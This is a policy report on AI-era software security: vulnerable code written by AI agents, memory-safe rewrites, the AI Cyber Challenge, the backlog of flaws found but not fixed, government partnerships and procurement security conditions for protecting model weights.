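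Agents increasingly write software, and tests have found much of it insecure. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) gave models 392 tasks, each asking for the server side of a small web application. They checked whether each program worked, then attacked it. On average, they could break into about half of the programs that worked.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 200 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%, so about five in six working solutions contained a vulnerability. The researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had also introduced vulnerabilities, so the rate of vulnerabilities in ordinary code should be much lower. Adding hints about the likely flaw to the request did not solve the problem.

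Both tests used models that are now far behind the frontier. Today's models are much better at finding vulnerabilities, which should help them avoid writing them. But a model that can find a flaw when asked may not look for one when it is adding a feature. The figures are most useful as evidence that working code can be badly insecure, and that a customer who tests only whether a program works won't notice.

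### Languages and proofs that rule flaws out

Some design choices remove a whole class of flaws, no matter who writes the code. In older languages such as C, a program can read or write beyond the memory set aside for it, and attackers use such errors to take control. The newer language Rust prevents this. Its compiler rejects programs that might use memory after releasing it, and the running program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Programmers can switch off some of the checks, but only in sections they mark as unsafe.

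Google's experience with Android suggests the effect is large. The company began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Google's *Rust in Android* (2025) estimated about 0.2 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can hardly explain a difference of several thousand times.

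Memory safety does not prevent other mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user may see a file. All six programming languages in Vero and colleagues' test were memory-safe, and the attackers still got into half of the working programs.

Formal verification can cover more. A programmer writes down exactly what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) fed random programs to compilers, the programs that translate source code for machines. They found more than 325 new bugs, but no wrong translations in the verified parts of one compiler, CompCert, after six years of processor time.

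The amount of work required has held back formal verification. Proving the correctness of 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a verified core for operating systems, took about 20 person-years. A proof also covers only what the specification states, so it doesn't rule out flaws in the specification itself.

AI may be making these methods cheaper. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Zig leaves much of memory safety to the programmer. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with help from a team, and the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year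 or two.

At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, a team of five would have cost $2.5–5 million. One engineer and the AI cost about $270,000, or 5–11% of that, not counting the team's help. Even if the estimate is optimistic, a saving of that size would make many more rewrites worthwhile.

But the speed and cost of a rewrite don't measure how much safer the software became. A faithful translation keeps the original's logical mistakes, and code translated in haste may rely on sections marked unsafe. Cheap rewriting weakens the cost argument for building security in early, although users remain exposed until the rewrite is finished.

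### Paying developers for secure code

Programmers often neglect security because nobody rewards it. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward would help, with 84 students in 14 teams on a software course at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria. The rewards were bonus points towards grades, not money. Some teams earned them for improving their security, and the others for general code quality.

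Three automatic scanners counted the security issues in each team's code. The researchers divided the count by the number of lines and compared the result with the one from the previous stage of the project. A team earned points if its issues per line fell and lost none if they rose.

Teams with the security bonus had significantly fewer issues per line of code (coefficient −0.396, p = 0.034), a reduction of about a third if the coefficient is read in the usual way. Code grew at a similar rate in both groups, so the bonus teams didn't lower their figure by padding their programs.

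The result is promising, but with only 14 teams, one or two unusually good ones could account for much of the difference. The scanners that decided the reward also measured the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the students wrote safer code or learned to satisfy the scanners. Because the reward is for improvement, a team that goes from ten issues per thousand lines to five earns points, while a team that stays at one earns none, even though its code has fewer issues.

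The experiment suggests that programmers respond when an employer rewards security, but it can't show that employers will offer the reward. A company that bears little of the loss from a breach has little reason to pay for the bonus, even if it works well. A customer or government that wants more security could pay instead, but it would need a measure that is harder to game than a scanner's count.

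## Public-private partnerships for AI security

A government that wants more security than companies will buy for themselves can form a public-private partnership, in which it shares the costs, work and decisions of a project with one or more firms over a long period. People use the term loosely, so comparing it with three arrangements that involve less sharing helps clarify it.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Example |
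| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | The government pays the supplier's price | The government chooses what to buy, and the supplier chooses how to make it | A ministry buys access to an AI model to scan its own code |
| Subsidy | The government pays part of a firm's costs | The firm, within the terms of the grant | A tax credit for security spending |
| Informal cooperation | Each side pays its own costs | Each side decides for itself and can stop at any time | A developer warns an agency about a flaw |
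| Partnership | Both contribute money, staff or facilities | Both, under rules they agreed in advance | A firm runs a laboratory that the government owns |

The differences between partnership and informal collaboration matter most when the two sides disagree, because partners have an agreed way to settle the dispute and informal collaborators can leave. More than 100 organisations, including several competing AI developers, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, but the open letter gives none of them a say in what the others spend.

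Gekker and colleagues cite a RAND analysis of American partnerships, whose contracts often run for more than twenty years. They warn that this older partnership model may not transfer easily to AI. In the past, the government was usually the main developer of the technology and could include security requirements from the start. Private companies developed frontier AI, so the government has to negotiate over systems that already exist.

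### Five forms

Gekker and colleagues describe five forms of partnership:

- infrastructure, such as a data centre built to military specifications;
- knowledge-sharing, in which government hackers test a developer's defences with methods that private testers can't copy;
- research into protections that take many years to develop, such as advanced cryptography;
- regulation, in which officials and companies work out security rules together so that the rules are technically feasible;
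- finance, meaning public money for expensive protections.

Some of these arrangements are partnerships only in a loose sense. Public funding alone is a subsidy, and a rule that the government would have imposed anyway is ordinary regulation. Regulation comes closer to a partnership when officials first test a requirement, such as audited access to model weights, with a few developers and change it if it doesn't work.

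Most existing examples involve knowledge-sharing. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the national laboratories use classified data to test models for chemical and biological risks. Developers couldn't run these tests themselves because they aren't allowed to see the data. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a June 2026 executive order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found, checked and repaired. Participation is voluntary, so the clearinghouse is closer to informal cooperation. CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government to prove insufficient over time, as companies come to have more to lose by being open.

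The most expensive proposal, in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, is for highly secure data centres that the government would own and run with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo would first build small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. A pilot site could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

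### How long each security level would take

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers can reach SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates, in about one year using private money. SL4 would take two to three years. SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies.

These are rough estimates. A developer that started from SL3 in 2026 would reach SL4 in 2028 or 2029. Anthropic already recommends roughly SL4 for models past its research threshold, so the gap between recommended and actual security could last for years even if funding were unlimited. The developer would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, at least two years later than the SL5 Task Force hopes.

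The paper argues that companies can't reach SL5 alone, partly because most of the benefit goes to the public. This externality doesn't by itself require a partnership, because a liability law or a compulsory standard could also make developers spend more on security.

The other reason is legal authority, which a company can't buy. Only a government can run a site under classified protections or mount counterintelligence operations. It can investigate an employee's finances and foreign contacts far more deeply than an ordinary employer can, prosecute people who lie on vetting forms, and negotiate with other governments. If SL5 depends on these powers, even a developer that bore the whole loss from a theft would need the government's help to reach it.

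The authors disclose that partnerships could bring Irregular more business, and that the firm's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop behind the rankings. The paper also suggests RAND, which employs several of the authors, as a neutral body to bring governments and companies together. RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had affected the recommendations. Nevo, a senior author of the paper, also led RAND's study of model weights, so the agreement among the three works is not independent confirmation.

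The rankings themselves don't look promotional. The workshop's 14 experts ranked partnerships sixth in importance, but they missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. To calculate cost-effectiveness, the paper divides a project's average importance by the product of the effort it needs and one more than the number of existing projects with the same aim. Partnerships scored 0.17, while an online hub of security resources scored 2.29. The experts rated partnerships more than four times as important as the hub, but the divisor for partnerships was about 60 times as large.

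### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has shown that a joint project can produce working tools. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours on versions of real programs in which the organisers had planted flaws.

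The table combines results from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| Result of the final | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 |
| Real, previously unplanned flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to patch | 45 minutes |
| Total spending on computing and AI models | $359,000 |
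| Average cost per successful task | about $152 |

The systems found 86% of the planted flaws by ARPA-H's count of 63, or 77% by the count of 70 in DARPA's slides. They also patched 11 real flaws, all in Java programs, but none of the six real flaws they found in C programs.

The $152 figure is the cost per successful task, which could be a patch, proof that a flaw existed, a correct judgment about an alert, or a report that linked such findings. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. The contest produced 54 distinct patches, 43 for planted flaws and 11 for real ones, so the running cost was about $6,600 per patch. Including the $8.5 million in prizes that DARPA (2025) offered for the final raises the cost to about $164,000 per patch. But the prizes paid for inventing the systems as well as for one week's patches, and DARPA has made all seven systems available as open source.

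The scoring rewarded fixing flaws more than finding them. A patch earned three to six points, while proof of a flaw earned one or two. The penalty for wrong answers was small. A team that was right only half the time on a challenge lost 6% of its points there, but a volunteer checking its reports would waste a lot of time on the wrong ones.

DARPA and ARPA-H also provided $1.4 million to help put the tools into use, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). That was about a sixth of the final's prize money.

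Companies soon did similar work on a larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that an automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them. Each flaw let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The model use cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The contest may have led to such tools a year or two sooner, but a government that ran it again now would be paying for something developers are already building.

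### Project Glasswing and the repair backlog

Project Glasswing is a company-led programme that offers Claude Mythos to selected organisations. Anthropic decides who joins and can change the terms. Participants found flaws quickly, but repairs have been much slower.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and some of the reports were probably recent or minor. Still, a gap this large suggests that repair is now the bottleneck.

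When a software project receives reports of security flaws faster than it can fix them, the effect of public money depends heavily on whether it funds finding flaws or fixing them. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open-source project receives 60 valid reports a month and its volunteers can fix 20. After a year, 480 known flaws remain. If a government pays to double the rate of discovery, 1,200 remain. If it pays to double the volunteers' capacity instead, they fix 40 a month and 240 remain. Paying for discovery alone might even do harm, because each unresolved report describes a flaw that attackers could exploit if the report leaked.

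Maintainers need time as well as money. Assuming four hours to check and install each patch, OpenAI's 948 Linux patches would take one person about two years of full-time work. OpenAI reports that the Linux maintainers are moving quickly, but Linux has many paid contributors, while a small project may have one volunteer. CSIS finds that open-source projects, small firms and local utilities often lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency. It recommends that Congress pay for work in these sectors, and suggests that a nonprofit could pool funds and technical help for open-source projects without taking away their independence.

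### The British government's hackathons

Flaws are easier to fix when the organisation that finds them also controls the code. In 2026 the British government ran weekly hackathons in which staff from nine public bodies used frontier AI models to scan their own published code. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including flaws that could have let outsiders run their own programs on government systems. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

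The month's work cost £13,000 in model use, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the salaries of the people who checked the results, which may well have been higher. Some of the findings were flaws the departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways.

One serious flaw was in the automated system that supported a major digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the system would run part of it as a program. This could have exposed the system's passwords and let the attacker approve code changes.

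The hackathons were closer to procurement than to partnership by the definition above, since the government bought access to the models and made its own decisions. They worked well in part because nobody had to negotiate over who would do the repairs. The official account still warns that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because AI agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

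### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, companies and volunteers had to repair a flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites and that no single organisation controls. In August, the security firm Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaw, which could let an attacker run code on those sites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second critical one.

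Calif was working under a programme that OpenAI started in June to help maintainers. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review what the AI finds and help with patches, because many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

The companies tried to keep the flaws secret until the patches were ready. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the process as in some ways a model of cooperation until it broke down at the end. News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The patches came out on 21 October. Five days later, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found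 no reports of mass exploitation.

PHP's maintainers led the repair and the release. According to OpenAI's October account, *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others contributed research and technical support. Website operators bore the cost of installing the patches and of any downtime. The companies' work greatly benefited people who had never paid them, which is evidence that firms do not ignore the public interest. But a company can end such a programme at any time, and one that gains customers or goodwill from famous discoveries has less to gain from months of routine repairs.

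OpenAI drew a five-stage plan for future emergencies from the experience. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets it out:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting providers, get early notice.
3. The group brings in governments. For PHP, these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
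4. Once the fix and the timetable are settled, maintainers tell a wider circle of operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

Maintainers make the final decision about who hears early. They consider how well an organisation can protect others, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret.

Telling more organisations about a vulnerability before the patch is ready increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would be about 10% with 20 organisations and about 63% with 200. Telling the extra 180 would be justified only if their preparation prevented more harm than the additional leaks caused. OpenAI has asked for advice on this balance and on how long the vulnerability should stay secret.

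The stages assign tasks but don't create a common budget. The lack of one will matter more as discoveries multiply, and OpenAI expects similar findings to "increase sharply in the coming months". A maintainer can drop other work for one emergency, but not every week. A lasting partnership could pay people to be on call, as towns pay firefighters, so that repairs don't depend on a volunteer being free or a company being interested.

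### The NSA's request to pause

AI companies and the US government have also cooperated on security without settled rules. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

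The companies responded on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) opposed slowing research into code-breaking methods but favoured careful disclosure. The request to slow the research seemed reasonable, since a method of breaking a widely used code could do enormous damage before anyone replaced the code. But Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and if she is right, a pause would mostly delay the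 defenders.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest that a private researcher lacks. It protects American communications but spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that worries one part of the agency could be useful to another. CSIS notes that the national security community has sometimes kept zero-days for its own use. No public evidence shows that the NSA had this motive here, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

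An agreement made beforehand could have specified what justifies a pause, how long one may last and who reviews it. A recent White House memorandum is a model for putting limits in writing. It lets vetted companies carry out certain surveillance of foreign cybercriminals, but each operation needs the government's written approval. In a CEPA article that discusses the memorandum, Roberto Baldoni, who founded Italy's cybersecurity agency, proposes a similar approach to AI emergencies. Governments would decide in advance which narrow, reversible steps a company may take on its own systems, such as suspending an agent, and keep authority over anything beyond them. Baldoni adds that public authority "exists only on paper" unless governments have enough technical skill to judge what companies tell them.

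### Would companies have spent the money anyway?

Public money is partly wasted if it pays for security that a company would have bought itself. In the earlier hypothetical, a programme costs $300 million and prevents expected losses of $400 million, of which the developer would bear only $40 million. The developer won't buy the programme alone, but will if the government pays $260 million.

If the developer would have bought the programme anyway, the $260 million subsidy mostly moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, and society loses only the economic cost of raising the tax. If that cost is 25 cents per dollar, the loss is $65 million. A subsidy that leads the developer to buy the programme gains society 400 − 300 − 65 = $35 million, while an unnecessary one loses $65 million. On these figures, the government should pay only if it is at least 65% sure that the developer wouldn't have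 bought the programme on its own.

That standard is hard to meet when the recipient is a frontier developer that can raise billions from investors and has weights worth stealing, and much easier to meet when it is a water company with two IT staff. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits to find and reduce vulnerabilities in critical or widely used systems. Matching gives recipients a reason to spend carefully, since part of the money is their own. But the organisations most able to fund their share are often those that would have paid for the work anyway, while the weakest may not be able to afford it.

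The risk of waste is lowest when the government contributes something that companies can't buy. Nevo proposes quarterly attacks on important AI systems by the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command, using zero-days, physical break-ins and an insider's login details. No developer can hire those teams, so their work can't directly replace private spending. The attacks could still make developers complacent about their own testing, which is a reason to require developers to fix the flaws that the government's hackers find.

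### Favoured firms, secrecy and dependence

Partnerships can also strengthen companies that are already ahead. If a government built one SL5 data centre and let two developers use it, they could offer security that no newcomer could match. CSIS suggests that the White House ask Glasswing's members, among other industry groups, to help set a baseline for the software the government buys. These companies know the subject well, but some would be helping to write requirements for their own products. CNAS (2026) recommends that policymakers define how much concentration in AI markets is acceptable and when companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

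The AI Cyber Challenge shows that public support doesn't have to favour incumbents. Anyone who met the entry conditions could compete, three of the seven finalists were academic teams, and rivals can now use all the winning systems. A secure data centre is harder to open up because each additional user gives attackers another possible way in. The government could still publish the conditions for access and reserve some capacity for smaller developers.

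Secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect and can hide a project that has achieved nothing. Yet governments have good reason to hide how they know about a foreign spy, as developers do to hide their remaining weak points. Gekker and colleagues recommend independent audits, perhaps under a joint board of officials and companies. Partnerships can also publish many results without helping attackers, such as total spending, the number of flaws fixed and the average repair time. The British government published its costs and described a serious flaw in detail after dealing with it.

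The hackathons also show the danger of depending on a foreign supplier. In June 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the United States had just barred non-American users from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the effect on the hackathons was unclear. At least one British agency had access a month later, since AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July. Still, a department that had built its defences around one company's model could have lost them over a weekend because of another country's decision.

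The British teams found that many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code once people had divided the work into small, well-defined steps. This suggests that a government that keeps control of those steps can replace one supplier's model with another's at fairly low cost. The same approach wouldn't help with a secure data centre, where the government and the supplier would depend on each other for decades.

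### Projects that outlast governments

Reaching SL5 would take at least five years, longer than an American presidential term. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) describes AI bodies inside government as politically fragile and gives the US AI Safety Institute as an example. The Biden administration created it, and the Trump administration turned it into CAISI with a different focus. Staff cuts at CISA likewise weakened the agency's work on secure design.

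If a government has a 15% chance of abandoning a project each year, the project has only a 44% chance of surviving five years. Cutting the annual risk to 5% raises this to 77%. Abandonment is especially harmful to protection against states, because a data centre with unfinished defences may be no better at stopping a state than a data centre with none. A developer that expects the government to withdraw also has less reason to invest its own share.

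Gekker and colleagues recommend multi-year funding and support from both main parties. Long contracts help, but they can also tie a government to a bad project, and a legislature can often find a way out of a contract it dislikes. Another option is to divide the work into parts that are useful even if the rest never happens. Nevo argues that each step in the SL5 proposal is useful on its own. Tests by government hackers would improve a developer's security at once, and better tools for vetting staff would remain useful even if nobody built the data centre.

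### The case for open defensive tools

A government could also pay for defensive tools that anyone may use. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for this. The alliance, a Linux Foundation project, wants defenders to be able to inspect their AI tools, adapt them and run them on their own machines. A hospital running its own tools wouldn't need an invitation to Glasswing, and no foreign government could cut off its access. The alliance's partners include cloud and security companies that may profit from selling services around free tools, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

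Open models are getting closer to the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open model at hacking that UK AISI had tested, and AISI found that it was four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. A small organisation can therefore wait a few months and use much of the frontier's capability for defence, though attackers can use the same capability.

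Attackers can also use many of the published tools. The systems from DARPA's contest, for example, can produce inputs that make a program crash, which is often the first step towards an attack. Finding flaws faster may help attackers more than defenders as long as repairs lag behind, because an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to install every important patch.

The risk of misuse is much smaller for tools that check whether a bug report is genuine, test a patch before release or restore a damaged system. Criminals gain little from these tools, which could save overworked maintainers hours on every report. Companies that sell access to powerful models have less reason to build them for small projects that can't pay, so public money is also less likely to replace private spending.

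## Security conditions on research funding, contracts and market access

A government can also push for better security without joining a project, by denying research funding, contracts or market access to developers whose defences are too weak. Developers can avoid these conditions by giving up what the government offers, so the strength of the conditions depends on how much developers want it. Frontier developers can easily do without research grants and could survive without government contracts, but few would give up a market as large as the European Union.

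### Security as the price of eligibility

A proposal from March 2026 would attach conditions to AI agents that can run whole intrusions by themselves. It has four parts:

1. Agencies set a security level, such as SL4 or SL5, that a developer must reach before it can join a research partnership or win a service contract.
2. Agencies use flexible contracts to test secure designs, then expand the ones that work.
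3. Developers, and the organisations that deploy the agents, write assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.
4. Developers keep verifiable logs of who built, copied and changed each system.

Other Transaction agreements are flexible contracts that fall outside most US procurement rules. An agency can negotiate the terms freely and pay for a prototype. If the agency chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can buy the finished version without another competition. For example, an agency could pay three companies to each build a secure enclave for model weights, have government hackers attack the enclaves, and buy the design that held out longest.

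Some of the protections that experts ranked highly in Gekker and colleagues' study would suit trials under prototype agreements. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield weights while a model is running, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. The Pentagon already used prototype agreements for its 2025 frontier AI deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. But the standard security clauses in defence contracts don't apply to these agreements automatically, so officials have to write security terms into each one.

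Timing is the proposal's main weakness. If developers are at roughly SL3 and need two to three years to reach SL4, an agency that required SL4 immediately would probably have no eligible bidders. It could instead require SL3 and a funded plan for SL4 now, and SL4 by 2029. It would also need a way to verify compliance, because nobody certifies companies against RAND's scale.

### How an assurance case works

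An assurance case breaks one claim into smaller, testable claims. For example, a developer might claim that criminals who got into its network couldn't copy a model's 2 terabytes of weights before staff stopped them.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The weights exist only inside one enclave | A monthly search of all the company's storage |
| Data can't leave the enclave faster than 0.1 megabytes per second | Engineers' attempts to exceed the limit |
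| Staff stop an intruder within seven days | Ten unannounced practice attacks |

In seven days an intruder could take about 60 gigabytes, or 3% of the weights. The argument holds even over eight weeks, about the time OpenAI needed to understand what its models were doing in the summer of 2026, because the intruder would still have only a quarter of the weights. It fails if the developer raises the limit a hundredfold to run more agents, since the intruder could then take the whole model within a week, or if there is a forgotten copy on somebody's laptop.

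The reviewer can also ask how strong the evidence is. Even if staff caught the intruder in all ten practice attacks, the true rate at which they miss intruders could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Real criminals may also be more skilled than the practice team.

Developers can also argue that a model couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried (an inability argument), or that safeguards would stop it (a control argument). An inability argument about hacking is hard to make for the strongest models now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into AISI's hardest practice network.

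Writing an assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft with a long record was safe. An agency that demands assurance cases therefore needs staff or contractors who will try to prove them wrong.

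Verifiable logs would give those reviewers a record to check. In a common design, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone later deletes or alters an entry, the codes no longer match. Reviewers can then confirm that nobody has rewritten the record, provided an outsider holds a copy of the latest code. They can't confirm from the log alone that the entries were true or complete, and a copy of the weights made outside the logged systems wouldn't appear in it.

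### Conditions on research money

American research funders already impose security conditions, but these mostly concern people's foreign ties. According to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by a university association, Congress has extended a limit on Pentagon funding for basic research that applies if a researcher receives support from an institution on a government list. A laboratory could comply with this limit and still keep a dangerous model on a badly protected server.

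White House guidelines from 2024 direct funding agencies to require a research security programme, including cybersecurity, at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. These requirements are general protections for universities, far below SL4.

Security conditions on research funding make most sense where a grant gives researchers something worth stealing, such as access to an unreleased model or funds to train a hacking agent. A university group that studies an open model has no secret weights to protect, so requiring it to meet SL4 would not make anything safer and might end the research.

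### Conditions on defence contracts

The strongest American rule for AI suppliers is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. It directs the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires and to require suppliers to follow it. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. It covers model weights, source code and training data, as well as the methods used to develop a system, which RAND's scale leaves out.

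Suppliers of the most capable systems would face the strictest requirements, with protection similar to that of national security systems, such as the computers used for intelligence and military command. This is the closest that American law comes to the SL4 or SL5 condition. The definition of a supplier includes a company with any "other agreement" with the Pentagon, which is broad enough to cover Other Transaction agreements. Changing the ordinary contracting rules wouldn't bind companies with those agreements, but Congress also allows the Secretary to take "other similar action".

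The section has two large gaps. It applies only to systems that the Pentagon acquires, and developers' most dangerous models may be ones they haven't sold. It also sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only one for a progress report to Congress, which was due on 16 June 2026.

Congress told the Defense Secretary to weigh the benefits of better security against any slowdown in AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this instruction with a January 2026 strategy memo from Pete Hegseth, which included the line "speed wins". They expect the Pentagon to lean towards speed unless Congress keeps asking questions. Another section of the act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, including their security, by January 2028. It exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research, which could include some of the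 most powerful systems.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists further measures, including one that instructs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by nation-states. The guidance could help developers who choose to follow it, but research funding, contracts and market access don't depend on doing so.

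Congress wanted the new framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to pass an outside assessment instead of grading themselves. The Pentagon suspended it in July after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). The suspension lasts while a task force reviews the programme (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*), and it left the Phase I self-assessments in place.

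Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that contractors' trouble meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason for the halt. If so, the Pentagon postponed outside checks partly because too many firms might have failed them. Harper (2026) reported in September, in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, that contractors' comments would help shape the changes. The comments may well improve a clumsy programme, but the contractors also have an interest in weaker checks.

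A contractor that overstates its security in a self-assessment takes a legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly made false claims for payment. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing enough to comply. A contract condition can therefore have more force than a voluntary pledge, even without an inspector. But someone, often an employee, has to discover the false claim and report it.

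By mid-October 2026, the full House of Representatives had passed the 2027 defence act, but the Senate had only approved it in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The reporting programme would help officials learn from failures, but it doesn't set a level of protection for developers' model weights.

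*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability within seven days. The accompanying guidance is voluntary, so a company could accurately report weak defences and keep its contract.

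S. 4656, another bill before the U.S. Congress, defines "contract" broadly enough to include agreements to train, test or host a model for the Pentagon. The broad definition matters because a developer can give or receive valuable information long before the military uses the finished system.

Procurement rules for civilian agencies focus on the government's own data. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs much of civilian procurement, and its new clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, suppliers must pass the clause on to subcontractors that develop or run the model, and report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service. It gives developers good reason to protect an agency's documents, but little additional reason to protect the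 model's weights.

### What a contract is worth to a developer

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four frontier developers were worth up to $200 million each. Suppose such a contract has a 30% profit margin and its security condition costs $500 million to meet (both figures are invented). The developer would earn $60 million but spend $500 million on security, so it would refuse. For the developer to accept, the government would have to pay at least $440 million (88%) of the security cost, or the security would have to bring the developer other gains of that size.

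| Value of the contract | Profit at 30% | Share of the $500 million the government must pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 million | $60 million | 88% |
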